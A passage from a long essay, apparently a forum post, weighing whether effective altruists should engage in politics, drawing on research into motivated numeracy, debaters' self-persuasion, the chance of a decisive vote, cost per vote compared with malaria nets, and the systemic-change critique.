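Kahan and colleagues think that people check a first impression only when they dislike it. Suppose that 223 appears under "decrease in crime". A numerate conservative dislikes the impression that the ban worked, does the division and discovers that it failed, while a numerate liberal likes the impression and stops there. On this account, skill with numbers widens the gap between the parties because people use it selectively. The estimates fit this account. High numeracy raised a conservative's chance of a correct answer by 21 points when the answer was welcome and by 3 points when it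 wasn't. It raised a liberal's chance by 32 points when the answer was welcome and by 11 when it wasn't.

The researchers add that this behaviour makes sense for the individual. One citizen's opinion about guns has almost no effect on crime, but the wrong opinion can make her friends stop trusting her. This is close to Yudkowsky's remark that conceding a point feels like treason.

If they are right, politics is a greater risk to a community full of mathematicians and programmers than to most people. But the original estimate was imprecise. The difference between the two gaps was 20 points, with a margin of error of 16 points, so the extra bias of numerate people could have been as small as 4 points.

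### What later researchers found

Later experiments have mostly confirmed that people favour their own side, but most have not found that numerate people do so more. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, gave 746 Western Europeans a similar problem about immigration policy and found that highly numerate people were no more polarised than others. Persson, Andersson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, repeated the test with hypotheses and analyses fixed in advance. Psychologists often cite this study as a failed replication, though some consider its results mixed.

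Kahan and Peters replied that the failures might be due to small samples of easily available volunteers, who don't represent the American public. To address this objection, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, recruited 2,355 Americans from a panel that a survey organisation had drawn at random from the population. They confirmed with one of the original authors that the panel was representative enough. Each participant received one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes. The researchers kept the original numbers in the table.

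Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics. Numeracy also helped, but just as much with unwelcome answers as with welcome ones. On gun control, the original study's topic, less numerate people showed more bias. The bias was 19 points for people below the median in numeracy and 2 points for those above it, and the 2 points could easily be chance. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, so it doesn't prove that numeracy protects people. Still, this study had about twice as many participants as the original and covered more topics, so I trust it more on whether numeracy makes bias worse.

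Researchers have found the bias on both sides of politics. Stagnaro and colleagues found no sign that numeracy was related to bias differently in liberal Democrats than in conservative Republicans. A 2022 study by Guay and Johnston, which Briggs, Donnelly and colleagues later re-examined, found little evidence that conservatives were more prone to politically motivated reasoning than liberals. Effective altruists, most of whom are on the left, therefore can't treat the bias as a problem that only their opponents have.

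But the bias does not appear on every political topic. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Maguire, Persson and colleagues (2022) tested 1,114 Democrats and Republicans with tables about masks, lockdowns, vaccines and other aspects of the pandemic. They found no significant difference between the parties on any topic, even though Americans quarrelled bitterly about these measures. Kahan and colleagues had expected the bias only where a factual belief has become a sign of membership in a group. They consider this rare, and point out that Americans do not divide by party over whether antibiotics work. But this doesn't explain the COVID-19 result, and nobody has a reliable way to tell in advance which topics will produce the bias.

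### Bias or different starting beliefs?

A person can treat welcome and unwelcome evidence differently without being unreasonable. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × strength of the evidence

Suppose a supporter of gun bans thinks there is an 80% chance that bans reduce crime (odds of 4 to 1), while an opponent puts the chance at 20% (1 to 4). Both read a study whose result is twice as likely if bans reduce crime as if they don't, so both should double their odds. The supporter moves to 8 to 1, or 89%, and the opponent to 1 to 2, or 33%. They still disagree, although both have responded correctly to the evidence.

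Tappin, Pennycook and Rand used this idea in an objection to Kahan's experiment, which Stagnaro and colleagues summarise. Numerate people may rely more than others on what they already believe about guns, and this could look like party loyalty. The participants had to say what the table showed, not whether bans work, so their beliefs about guns were irrelevant to the task. But someone unsure of her arithmetic has to guess, and it is natural to guess the answer that seems more likely to be true.

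Stagnaro and colleagues tested the objection by also recording what participants already believed about the policy. Accounting for these beliefs reduced the effect of political identity only from 9.3 to 8.1 points, and the beliefs had a separate effect of about 6 points. Survey answers measure beliefs only roughly, so prior beliefs may explain some of the remaining 8 points, but probably not all of them.

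A neglected result from Kahan and colleagues also suggests that people's expectations affect their answers regardless of party. With politics and numeracy controlled for, participants were 26 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the table showed that the ban had increased crime. The researchers had not predicted this, and they suggest that many people across the political spectrum expected the ban to fail.

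If two members of a forum read the same study of the minimum wage and still disagree, neither has necessarily been "mind-killed", in the sense of having stopped thinking. To judge that, an observer would need to know what each believed before, and whether each would have spotted the same flaw in a study with the opposite result.

### Easier evidence, less bias

In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (2025), Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues tried to reduce the bias by making the problem easier. In two experiments with about 1,000 UK residents each, they replaced guns with an invented study of German towns that had relaxed their rules on Muslim prayer rooms. Participants had to work out whether support for Islamic extremism had risen or fallen. The main analysis compared those with the highest and lowest scores on a scale of right-wing authoritarianism, which measures conservative and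 traditional attitudes as well as respect for authority.

On the first attempt in the first experiment, 70.5% of the low scorers answered correctly when extremism had fallen in these towns, but only 52.3% did when it had risen. High scorers did better when extremism had risen (53.7% correct) than when it had fallen (30.6%), but this difference was not statistically significant. The researchers then explained in writing how to do the calculation, which reduced the bias only slightly. They suspect that many participants didn't read the explanation. In the second experiment, they put the percentages in the table itself, and the bias fell substantially.

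People seem to rely on their politics mainly when finding the right answer takes work. The figures for particular groups are less certain. In the first experiment, high scorers also did much better on one version of the skin-cream problem, which has nothing to do with politics, than on the other (67.9% against 36.0%). The researchers had not predicted this difference.

Numerate people were no more biased towards their own side than others in this experiment either. But their accuracy fell from 88.5% on the skin cream problem to 68.3% on the political one about prayer rooms, similar to the fall from 75% to 57% in Kahan's top tenth. The topics differ in more than politics, so party feeling may not explain all of the fall. Still, the results fit well with Yudkowsky's original advice about examples, which implies that someone teaching students to read such a table should use the skin cream.

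A political topic therefore does seem to distort judgement, but the best estimate of the bias is about 9 points on a hard puzzle, and less when someone has already done the arithmetic. In the first UK experiment, the most numerate participants outscored the least numerate by 35 points. Poor arithmetic lowered scores more than politics did, and "mind-killer" is too strong a word for a bias of this size.

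### Does arguing for a side change what people believe?

Campaigners usually choose causes they already believe in, so simply comparing them with other people can't show whether campaigning has changed their beliefs. Debating competitions avoid this problem because the organisers randomly assign debaters to argue for or against a motion.

In *Self-Persuasion* (2021), Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele studied 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments between 2019 and 2021. Teams learned the motion and their side, prepared for 15 minutes and then debated for about an hour. The motions covered topics such as immigration, climate change and the regulation of technology companies. The researchers surveyed the debaters before the tournament and just before and after each debate.

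They measured three things. The first was belief in factual statements that would help one side. For a motion regretting free movement in the European Union, for instance, debaters estimated the probability that over 35% of Britons in a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in Europe's passport-free zone. The researchers also asked how likely teams on the same side were to win in the other rooms, to measure debaters' confidence in the case rather than in their own skill. Finally, debaters divided money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

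Debaters who only pretended to believe in their side would have lost money on average, because the researchers rewarded accurate estimates with a better chance of a cash prize:

chance of the prize = 1 − (outcome − stated probability)²

The outcome is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose a debater thinks a statement is 70% likely to be true. If she reports 70%, she has a 91% chance of the prize if the statement is true and a 51% chance if it is false, or 79% overall by her own estimate. If she exaggerates and reports 90%, her overall chance falls to 75%.

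Before the debaters knew their sides, the two groups held the same factual beliefs on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, their factual beliefs differed by 7 percentage points and their confidence in the motion by 6, but they did not clearly differ in how they divided the money. After the debate, the gap was about 5 points in factual beliefs and about 8 in confidence, and a small gap had opened in the donations. Because sides were assigned at random, the role itself must have caused the differences.

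The effects were only about a fifth as large as the average in earlier laboratory studies, but they were hard to remove. Raising the prize from €5 to €50 made no clear difference. More experienced and successful debaters shifted less in their factual beliefs, but no less in their confidence. The tournament judges predicted that debaters would persuade themselves, so the debating community evidently has this problem despite knowing about it.

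Part of the explanation is that debaters put more effort into finding arguments for their own side and then fail to allow for this when they judge the question. Believing one's own case also helps, since debaters whose beliefs happened to match their assigned side received higher scores. *Persuasion and self persuasion* (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2020) describes an earlier laboratory study in which people became more confident in their own test results when they heard that they could earn money by persuading others. When the researchers manipulated confidence directly, greater confidence made people more persuasive.

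Hearing the other side did not undo the effect. After an hour of political argument, debaters could list more arguments for their opponents' position than before, but the gap in belief between the two assigned sides was about the same size. Taber and Lodge had reported in 2006 that exposure to opposing views could harden the views people already held, but Schwardmann and colleagues found that left-leaning and right-leaning debaters moved closer together during the debates.

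The claim that arguing for a side changes beliefs has the best support of the three, since it rests on random assignment, real incentives and experienced people. But the debaters spent about an hour on each motion and might argue the other side in the next round, so it is uncertain how much beliefs change when someone argues for the same side for years. The effect could grow with time for a professional campaigner, whose salary and friendships depend on the cause, though it may also be small for someone who was already convinced at the start.

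### From one person to an organisation

None of these researchers tested whether campaigning corrupts an organisation. They studied people answering questions on a computer and students in teams of two. An organisation may correct its members' errors or reinforce them.

A bias that hardly matters in one person can become the largest error in a group whose members all argue for the same thing. Suppose that ten employees estimate the chance that a proposed law would work, and that each is typically wrong by 20 points in either direction, independently of the others. Averaging the estimates cancels most of these errors, leaving a typical error of about 6 points (20 divided by the square root of 10). Now suppose that campaigning for the law makes every employee 7 points more optimistic. Averaging doesn't reduce this shared error, so with a hundred employees it would still be 7 points, while the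 independent errors would shrink to 2.

The calculation also suggests that an organisation should lose less accuracy if it assigns some of its staff to argue against its own campaign, and lets someone else weigh the arguments, than if everyone argues for the campaign. The proposition and opposition debaters moved about equally far in opposite directions. At the online tournaments, the judges, who answered the same questions but had no side to defend, gave answers between those of the two groups.

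An organisation that campaigns may also hire only people who agree with the campaign, or its donors may object if it publishes an awkward result. These worries are reasonable, but they apply equally to a research institute with a favourite theory or a charity whose income depends on one programme. Researchers could test the claim about campaigning by collecting forecasts from the staff of several organisations, both before some of those organisations begin to campaign and for some years afterwards, and scoring the forecasts against what happened.

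### Abstention or safeguards?

Staying out of campaigns does little to stop political topics from distorting people's reasoning. An effective altruist who never volunteers for a candidate or gives one money still has political loyalties and has to judge whether policies work. It would help more to present evidence as percentages, or to have analysts interpret a table before they know which column stands for success.

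Kahan and colleagues wanted to prevent positions on factual questions from becoming signs of party membership. They did not recommend that citizens withdraw from politics or leave policy to experts. Their concern gives campaigners a reason for restraint, though it has more to do with other people's reasoning than with the campaigners' own. A campaign that ties a scientific question to one party may lead millions of people to judge the evidence by their loyalties. Campaigners can reduce that risk by seeking allies in both parties.

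Self-persuasion also happens when people argue for a side in fields other than politics. A charity that writes a fundraising appeal for malaria nets is arguing for a side, and so is an academic who defends a theory. If self-persuasion were reason enough to avoid politics, effective altruists would also have to give up much of their ordinary work.

There are easier precautions. In a 1995 laboratory study listed by Schwardmann and colleagues, Babcock and colleagues asked pairs of people to negotiate over an invented court case. The two sides differed more about what a fair settlement would be when they learned their roles before reading the evidence than when they learned them afterwards. An exact replication found an effect about half as large. A group considering whether to support a bill could therefore write down its assessment, including the strongest reasons against the bill, before deciding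 whether to campaign. It could also have different people do the research and the advocacy.

Such precautions take staff time, and an advocate who keeps the weaknesses of her case in mind may be less convincing, if confidence helps people persuade. A small institute that officials value only for its impartial advice may reasonably leave campaigning to others, but this division of labour gives other effective altruists no reason to stay out. Anyone who argues that nobody in the movement should campaign would have to show that the loss of accuracy does more harm than the campaigns do good, which depends on how much political action can accomplish.

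## Does politics fail effective altruism's own tests?

Someone who trusts effective altruists to reason well about politics may still expect them to waste money on it. Members who want the movement to stay out of politics give four practical reasons: popular causes are already crowded, the spending of opposing parties cancels out, results are hard to measure, and taking part damages people's reputations and careers. These are claims about what one more dollar or hour achieves, so we can examine them with the arithmetic that effective altruists apply to malaria nets.

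### Pulling the rope sideways

The economist Robin Hanson gave the best-known version of the argument from crowding in *Policy Tug-O-War*, on Overcoming Bias. Econlib (2007) quoted it that May, three months after Yudkowsky's essay. Hanson pictures every possible policy as a point in a space with thousands or millions of dimensions. The overall tax rate is one dimension, and the rule for taxing a person whose income changes from year to year is another. Most debate covers only a few of these dimensions. Hanson cites the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal, who explained 85% of the variation in US Congressional votes with a single dimension. He thinks this reflects how people form coalitions and is little guide to which policies matter.

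Hanson compares each familiar political dispute to a tug-of-war between two large teams, where a newcomer who joins one side hardly moves the rope. He advises pulling the rope sideways instead. On taxes, for example, a reformer could leave alone the overall rate and the share paid by the rich, and ask whether this year's tax should depend on last year's income. Few people will bother to resist such a change, and because few have considered it, the reformer has a better chance of finding a real improvement. In the familiar disputes, she has little reason to think she knows better than everyone already involved.

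Hanson admits that the method makes backing harder to find. Listeners will try to translate the proposal into support for higher or lower taxes, and if they can't, they will suspect the speaker of disloyalty to their side. Hanson later recommended the method to political commentators as a remedy for polarisation in *To Oppose Polarization, Tug Sideways*. By the time a LessWrong member wrote *Pulling the Rope Sideways*, the phrase had become a slogan for people who want to change policy.

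Hanson was telling people how to improve policy, so his advice supports a good deal of political work, such as persuading a ministry to test paint for lead. But his claim that few will resist is too optimistic when a change would cost an organised group money. Farmed animal welfare is not a main dispute between the American parties, yet the pork industry fought state ballot measures that banned the sale of products from farms with lower welfare standards. Holly Elmore, an effective altruist, discussed the industry's challenge in *Should we be doing politics at all?* (2022). The Supreme Court upheld California's law in 2023, after a long legal fight.

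The success of a policy outside the main partisan disputes can also depend on which side wins them. For example, a better rule for testing paint achieves nothing if the next government closes the agency that enforces it.

### When donations cancel out

In *Moral Trade* (2015), Toby Ord, the philosopher who founded the effective altruist group Giving What We Can, shows how political spending can be wasted. He imagines that Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a charity that opposes a gun-control bill, while her colleague Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a charity that supports it. If the charities are equally effective, the two gifts don't change the bill's chances of passing. Both colleagues admire Oxfam and would rather it received the full $2,000, so they agree to send the money there instead.

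Ord defines "moral trade" as any trade made possible by differences in people's moral views, and he points out that Republican and Democratic donors could make the same deal. The deal works even if the donors disagree about the facts. Suppose each colleague thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's. Rebecca then believes that the two $1,000 gifts together do as much for gun rights as $500 to her charity alone. The deal would send $2,000 to Oxfam, four times that amount, so she should accept it if she thinks a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to her charity. The colleagues don't need equal budgets either. If Christopher had planned to give $10,000, they could each redirect $1,000, and he could still give $9,000 to gun control.

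LessWrong members had suggested such a swap five years earlier, in the comments on Carl Shulman's *Politics as Charity* (2010). A Democrat and a Republican would each send $50 to fight world hunger instead of giving it to their parties. Another reader soon pointed out that someone who had always meant to give the $50 to charity could pretend to be a party donor and trick an opponent into withdrawing a real political gift. Jeff Kaufman also discussed the problem of trust in *Counterfactual Trust* (2014), a post about Ord's idea.

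Shulman's readers proposed several safeguards. A website could send unmatched money to the donor's stated party, so an impostor would risk funding a party he didn't support. Traders could look up each other's past donations in public records. The parties could agree to give away equal sums, though one reader doubted party employees would volunteer to cut their own budgets.

A donor who can't find a trustworthy partner is in a different position. If Christopher alone sends his $1,000 to Oxfam, Rebecca's gift goes unopposed and the bill is more likely to fail. His gift to gun control would have had an effect, because it would have offset hers. One of Shulman's readers described the situation as a game in which "cooperate" means giving nothing. Both sides would gain if both stopped, but neither gains by stopping alone. Donors whose gifts cancel out therefore have a good reason to look for a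 trade, but without one, a donor still has to ask whether $1,000 does more good by offsetting an opponent or by going to Oxfam.

### The chance that one vote decides an election

To answer that, we need to know how much a small political act achieves, and researchers have studied voting most closely. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, calculated the chance that one vote would decide the US presidential election of 2008. Each state has a number of electoral votes, and a candidate needs 270 of them to win. The calculation is:

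chance of deciding the election = chance that the state is critical × chance that the state is tied if it is critical

One vote can decide a US presidential election only if the voter's state is otherwise tied and neither candidate can reach 270 electoral votes without it. "What Is the Probability Your Vote Will Make a Difference?" used polls from a week before the 2008 election to estimate that a voter in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire or Colorado had about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the result. The average for all American voters was 1 in 60 million.

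The chance varies enormously between states. A forecaster who posts on Twitter as pakremp repeated the calculation for the 2016 election, with these results among others:

| State | Chance that the state is critical | Chance of a tie if it is | Chance that one vote decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire | 4% | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Pennsylvania | 17% | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 2 million |
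| Ohio | 7% | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 20 million |
| California | 61% | 1 in 4 billion | 1 in 7 billion |
| Oklahoma | 3% | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 30 billion |

California's many electoral votes often make it critical to the outcome of a presidential election, but its voters lean so heavily Democratic that a tie there is extremely unlikely.

Some philosophers and economists have reached far smaller estimates. In a 2012 post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, *On the probability of being decisive*, the philosopher Jason Brennan explained that he had used a formula from Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky to argue against a duty to vote. He acknowledged that Gelman's statistical method might be right, but complained that he had not seen Gelman explain where the others went wrong.

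The formula treats each voter as a coin with a known bias. If a million voters each have a 50.5% chance of choosing the favourite, she will almost certainly win by about 10,000 votes, and the chance of a tie is less than one in a billion billion. But before an election, nobody knows that the figure is 50.5% and not 49.8%. Suppose we can infer from the polls only that the result will lie between a win by 100,000 votes and a loss by 100,000, with every margin about equally likely. The chance that one more vote changes the winner is then about 1 in 200,000.

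Ord later sent Gelman a proof of a more general result, which Gelman published in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024). It shows that if the forecast of the vote share has a single peak and the underdog has a reasonable chance of winning, one voter's chance of being decisive can't be much lower than 1 divided by the number of voters. The proof covers elections with a single level, such as a vote for a mayor, but not the American electoral college. In a larger electorate, a voter is less likely to be decisive, but the result affects more people, and the two changes roughly cancel. Ord concludes that voting does more good than harm roughly when electing the better candidate would benefit the average citizen more than the voter gives up by voting.

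People sometimes object that lawyers and judges settle any election that comes down to one vote. Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers, answers this in *If you care about social impact, why is voting important?* He argues that each extra vote makes a candidate who is slightly ahead more likely to avoid a court battle, and one who is slightly behind more likely to win it. The influence of a vote is spread over many close results, but the total is about the same.

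### What a vote is worth if the voter may be wrong

A vote with a tiny chance of deciding an election can still be valuable if enough depends on the result. 80,000 Hours estimated in 2020 that the US federal government would spend about $17.5 trillion over four years. If one party would spend 0.5% of national income on foreign aid and the other 0.3%, a vote with a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election would move $17,800 into foreign aid on average.

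That assumes that the voter knows which party will do what, and that the larger aid budget is better. We can include the risk of a mistake in the formula:

expected value of a vote = p × V × (2q − 1)

Here p is the chance of deciding the election, V is how much better the better outcome is, and q is the probability that the voter has picked the better side. A mistaken vote does as much harm as a correct one does good, so if the vote decides the election, it gains V with probability q and loses V with probability 1 − q, for an expected gain of V × (2q − 1).

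If p is 1 in 10 million and V is $300 billion, or about $900 for each American, a vote by someone who is certain to be right is worth $30,000 to the country. If the voter has a 75% chance of being right (q = 0.75), the vote is worth $15,000, or half as much, as Wiblin writes. At q = 0.55 it is worth $3,000, and at q = 0.5 it is worth nothing. A person who picks the worse side more often than not does harm on average by voting, and the harm grows with the importance of the election.

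Yudkowsky's worry matters to this calculation because a partisan may overestimate the value of her vote. If she feels 90% sure and values it at $24,000, but her judgement is right only 55% of the time, her estimate is eight times too high. She may also overrate V, because people who see politics as a battle tend to think the other side's victory would be a catastrophe. Neither error affects p, which comes from polls.

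A modest bias inflates the apparent value of a vote by a larger proportion when the choice is close. As the previous section noted, fifteen minutes of preparation for a debate created a gap of 7 percentage points between the two sides' factual beliefs. If a bias of that size raises a voter's estimate of q from 0.55 to 0.62, the apparent value of her vote more than doubles, from $3,000 to $7,200. If it raises q from 0.90 to 0.97, the value rises by less than a fifth, from $24,000 to $28,200. An effective altruist who finds the two candidates hard to tell apart should therefore distrust a sudden conviction that the election is worth a lot of her time.

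In any close election, about as many people support one side as the other. This is also a reason to keep q near one half, because a voter needs grounds for trusting her own judgement over her opponents'. Wiblin replies that most voters know little about politics. In a 2014 survey, only 38% of Americans knew that Republicans controlled the House of Representatives. Many voters also aren't trying to choose what is best for the world, and instead vote from habit or for their own interests. This is a good reason to think that a careful, altruistic voter does better than a coin toss, but knowing who controls the House is much easier than knowing whose economic policy will work. Clever voters also can't assume that their q is high, because being good with numbers did not reliably protect people from political bias in the experiments.

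Wiblin suggests that someone who ignores politics between elections might need a week's work to choose well, which could make voting take 10 to 100 times as long as the trip to the polling station alone. Someone with an important job might do more good by spending that week on it. He offers two shortcuts: asking a better-informed friend with similar values, and checking which candidate people in other countries prefer. He accepted in *How much does a vote matter?* (2020), his summary for the EA Forum, that some people do better to ignore politics altogether. He also said in 80,000 Hours' *Does your vote matter?* (2024) that it wasn't important for him to vote in that year's British election, because his constituency was so uncompetitive.

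### Are donations a better buy than malaria nets?

A citizen has only one vote, but a donor can pay for campaigns that bring others to the polls. Shulman's *Politics as Charity* compares such spending with the charities that effective altruists usually recommend. He notes that politicians spend much of their time raising money, so they evidently think it wins votes. But political scientists can predict presidential elections quite well from the economy and the president's popularity before the campaigns begin, which suggests that campaigns matter little. Correlations between money and votes can't show how many votes the money wins, because popular candidates also raise more money.

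Shulman relied most on randomised experiments, in which campaigners contact some voters and not others and then check who voted. Donald Green and Alan Gerber had reviewed dozens of them. Knocking on doors produced one extra vote for every 14 people contacted, at about $29 a vote. Calls by volunteers cost $38 a vote and calls by untrained commercial callers $90. Researchers can measure turnout about as rigorously as they measure the use of malaria nets, so the complaint that nobody can measure political results is only partly right.

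The published estimates of cost per vote are probably too low. Shulman warned that researchers may be less likely to publish experiments that found no effect, and that the true cost could easily exceed $1,000. A campaign also wastes money when it mobilises the opponent's supporters. If 250 of 1,000 new voters support the opponent, the candidate gains a net 500 votes. 80,000 Hours cites a 2020 paper on television advertising in presidential elections that implied a cost of $100 to $1,000 per vote, and considers this range more typical of modern campaigns.

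We can compare a political donation with a gift to charity by dividing the value of a vote by its cost. The table uses the same p and V as before.

| Probability of having picked the better side (q) | Value of one vote | Value per dollar at $100 a vote | Value per dollar at $1,000 a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30,000 | $300 | $30 |
| 0.75 | $15,000 | $150 | $15 |
| 0.55 | $3,000 | $30 | $3 |

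Every figure in the last two columns is greater than $1, so even a doubtful donation appears to do more good than giving the money to an average American. But effective altruists have better alternatives. 80,000 Hours supposes, for comparison, that the best charity can do as much good with $1 as $100 would do if given to people in the donor's own country. By that standard, political giving does more good than charity only if votes are cheap and the donor is at least two-thirds sure she has picked the better side. At $1,000 a vote, charity does more good even if she is certain. Donors in the United States can also deduct gifts to charities from their taxable income, but not gifts to campaigns.

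Shulman's own calculation had a similar result. He assumed that a vote costs between $50 and $5,000 and has a 1 in 25 million chance of deciding a presidential election, if the donor waits for a close one. In 2010, the Against Malaria Foundation could save a child's life for about $3,000. At $50 a vote, that money would buy 60 votes, with a combined chance of about 1 in 417,000 of deciding the election. To match the malaria donation, electing the better president would have to do as much good as preventing over 400,000 malaria deaths. At $5,000 a vote, it would have to do as much good as preventing over 40 million, and Shulman thought the higher numbers more likely. He concluded that careful voting might be useful volunteer work even if political donations were not worthwhile.

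V is the least certain of these numbers, because no experiment can show what the losing candidate would have done in office. 80,000 Hours gives the example of George W. Bush, whose invasion of Iraq led to hundreds of thousands of civilian deaths, but whose programme against HIV in Africa probably saved several million lives. A donor who had read every poll in 2000 could hardly have predicted either. Anyone who estimates that V is high should be able to name the decisions that the candidates would make differently and say how likely each one is.

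### Neglected openings in a crowded field

Shulman's result applies to presidential elections, perhaps the most crowded contests in the world. Effective altruists often extend it to politics as a whole by appealing to neglectedness, one of their three tests for choosing causes. But neglectedness is only a rule of thumb for marginal returns, the good that the next dollar does. It works because people usually take the best opportunities first, so a well-funded field has only worse ones left. The rule can mislead us if existing donors aren't looking for the best opportunities, or if we define the field too broadly.

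Politics is a broad field. Suppose a presidential campaign has $1 billion and a campaign for a state bill has $200,000. A $10,000 gift raises the first budget by 0.001% and the second by 5%, a proportional increase 5,000 times as large. The state bill can therefore be far less important than the presidency and still be the better buy. Someone who looks only at total political spending will miss this, just as someone who looked only at total health spending would have missed lead poisoning.

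Party primaries often attract less money per voter than general elections. In 2020, 80,000 Hours estimated that Joe Biden, Donald Trump and their allies would have about $30 to spend per voter in the decisive states. Biden's campaign had about $3 per voter during the Democratic primaries. Voters also switch candidates within their party more readily than they switch parties. But candidates of the same party usually differ less, so V is smaller. A primary is most attractive when the candidates disagree sharply about an issue that other donors ignore. Eric Neyman made this kind of case in an October 2025 EA Forum post asking readers to consider donating to Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act on AI safety.

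But small races aren't always cheap. The most extreme case that 80,000 Hours found in 2020 was a Senate campaign in Alaska, where one candidate had raised $57 for each person who had voted in the state in 2016. Donors know that a Senate seat from a small state counts as much as one from a large state, so they had already given heavily to the race.

Obscure rules are another possible opening, because officials may hear from only a few people about a rule such as the limit on lead in spices. *Effective political action*, a post by the head of an Australian policy institute, points out that many of the problems effective altruists care about need government action, especially those that threaten future generations. But people may also neglect an opening because it is hopeless. Elmore doubted that people would find "$1000 bills on the ground" in politics, since a measure that most people support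 tends to be law already or to have little effect.

Members still disagree about how to apply the tests. In the comments on *Politics is an EA blindspot*, an August 2025 post, readers asked for evidence that politics was neglected or tractable. One answer was that the tests don't apply to politics. This is too convenient, because the tests are proxies for marginal return, which matters for any use of money. Someone who had helped with the post gave a better answer, based on expected value, with estimates that critics can dispute individually. They said that political work nearly always has a low chance of success and a high reward, and that donations in the 2024 election had probably been competitive with many top charities, though not obviously the best choice.

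### Reputation and careers

The calculations so far leave out how taking part in politics can hurt a person's career. US campaigns report the names of their larger donors to the FEC, which publishes them. These records would help two moral traders check up on each other, but they also let a future employer see whom an applicant supported. A policy researcher who has donated to Democrats may find it harder to get a post under a Republican president, as may a Republican donor under a Democratic president.

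This risk depends heavily on the donor's plans. Suppose that a gift of $3,500 gives a researcher an extra 2% chance of missing a government post in which she would have done $500,000 worth of good. The expected loss is $10,000 worth of good, almost three times the gift. A software engineer who earns to give and will never apply for such a post loses almost nothing. The 2% is invented, and the real figure would be hard to discover because rejected applicants seldom learn why. The risk also depends on the form of action. Ballots are secret and the FEC does not publish lists of volunteers, so someone who hopes to work in government can vote, and perhaps knock on doors, without leaving a donation on record.

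Elmore published her post on the EA Forum on 3 November 2022, five days before the US midterm elections. She found the arguments against politics persuasive but wondered whether they had become "an unquestioned dogma". She thought members held political work to stricter standards than anything else. She doubted that charities in poor countries never had to pay bribes, yet effective altruists objected when one of their own talked like a politician to win an election. The movement's reputation was one of the main subjects of the discussion that followed.

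She also worried that if a state bans one rat poison, pest controllers may switch to another that is nearly as cruel, and campaigners may have to spend years closing loopholes. She feared, too, that seeking the greatest possible leverage over the law could subvert democracy, because the public may not want what the campaigners want. She proposed separating the people who decide which problems matter most from the people who run political campaigns.

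Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, replied that the movement should avoid partisan politics. He argued that effective altruists were too uniformly left-leaning to correct one another's biases, and that party disputes were often neither neglected nor tractable. He expected members under 40 to become pawns of people who understood power better. He said he spent too much time on political Twitter himself, and warned that politics is addictive and would draw people away from their causes.

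Elmore answered that she disliked politics too but could not avoid it. Even if she had a perfect contraceptive for rats, she said, she would have to get it past regulators and special interests. Miller then agreed there was a reasonable case for political work on issues like rat poison, which have no obvious partisan side and which most politicians have never considered. He also approved of outreach to congressional staff of both parties. By the end, the two were close to Hanson's advice, and Miller still objected mainly to open alliances with a party.

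Other readers disagreed about what outsiders would think of effective altruists entering politics. Duarte M wrote that some members' political campaigning had put him off the whole movement, and he doubted that money spent on influencing a government could do more good than malaria nets. He may be right about most presidential donations, but the Bangladeshi campaign against lead in turmeric is a strong counterexample. Elmore thought that many people would find effective altruists less sincere if they refused to join contentious fights, and that a campaign against a cruel poison was easier to understand than much of the movement's other work. Peter, who had worked on political campaigns, said that people seem more willing to vote for animal welfare than to pay for it, which favours ballot measures over appeals to shoppers. Another reader who worked in politics, minthin, asked what doing nothing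 would cause, since inaction tends to help whoever already holds power.

Birnbaum (2024) revived the argument from reputation in a June 2024 Forum post, *EAs Shouldn't Talk About (Most) Politics*. A reader called Mjreard thought most of it was almost trivially true and was surprised that three people had marked their disagreement. Popular issues already get plenty of attention, and they are hard to shift because people are psychologically committed to a side. An effective altruist who takes a position on one adds little to the debate, but may turn people who disagree against the less familiar causes where her help would count for more. Mjreard wanted members to know about this drawback and decide for themselves whether to speak.

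His one reservation about silence was that if effective altruists took part in political debates elsewhere, outsiders might see them as politically diverse and well informed about both sides, and take their other ideas more seriously. He gave the writers Scott Alexander and Ezra Klein as models. He thought this would work only if members did not argue over which political views belong in effective altruism, because such arguments were likely to push people who already engaged with its ideas further towards their own politics.

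## Does effective altruism neglect systemic change?

On the practical arguments, donors may stay out of politics if they calculate that other giving does more good. Some philosophers and political scientists reply that nobody really stays out, because a donor who buys malaria nets and leaves tax, trade and health policy alone helps to keep those policies as they are. They say that effective altruism neglects systemic change, meaning change to laws, institutions or the distribution of power, as opposed to aid given within the existing system.

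Several critics made this complaint in 2015, when the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, published *Doing Good Better*. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan, in her London Review of Books review *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, called effective altruism "a conservative movement" and wrote that MacAskill did not address the deep sources of global misery, such as debt, war, corruption and the exploitation of labour. The idea is much older than the movement. Lechterman (2020), in *The Effective Altruist's Political Problem*, finds versions of it in Wollstonecraft, Kant, Marx, Mill and Martin Luther King. He calls it the palliative critique, because these critics compare charity to treating the symptoms of a disease.

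Some critics think effective altruists underestimate how much good reform does, and others think their methods favour whatever is easy to measure. Still others deny that rich donors have any right to decide such matters. Effective altruists could accept the first two criticisms without changing their principles, but that is harder with the third.

### Malaria nets and health ministries

Lechterman argues that malaria and parasitic worms persist largely because of bad public policy. People in Japan's Yamanashi Prefecture had suffered from schistosomiasis, a disease caused by worms, for four hundred years. Local governments campaigned against it and declared it eradicated in 1996. In 2018, the World Health Organization certified Paraguay as free of malaria and credited government policy. Foreign donors who hand out nets and pills do little to build health systems that could eliminate these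 diseases.

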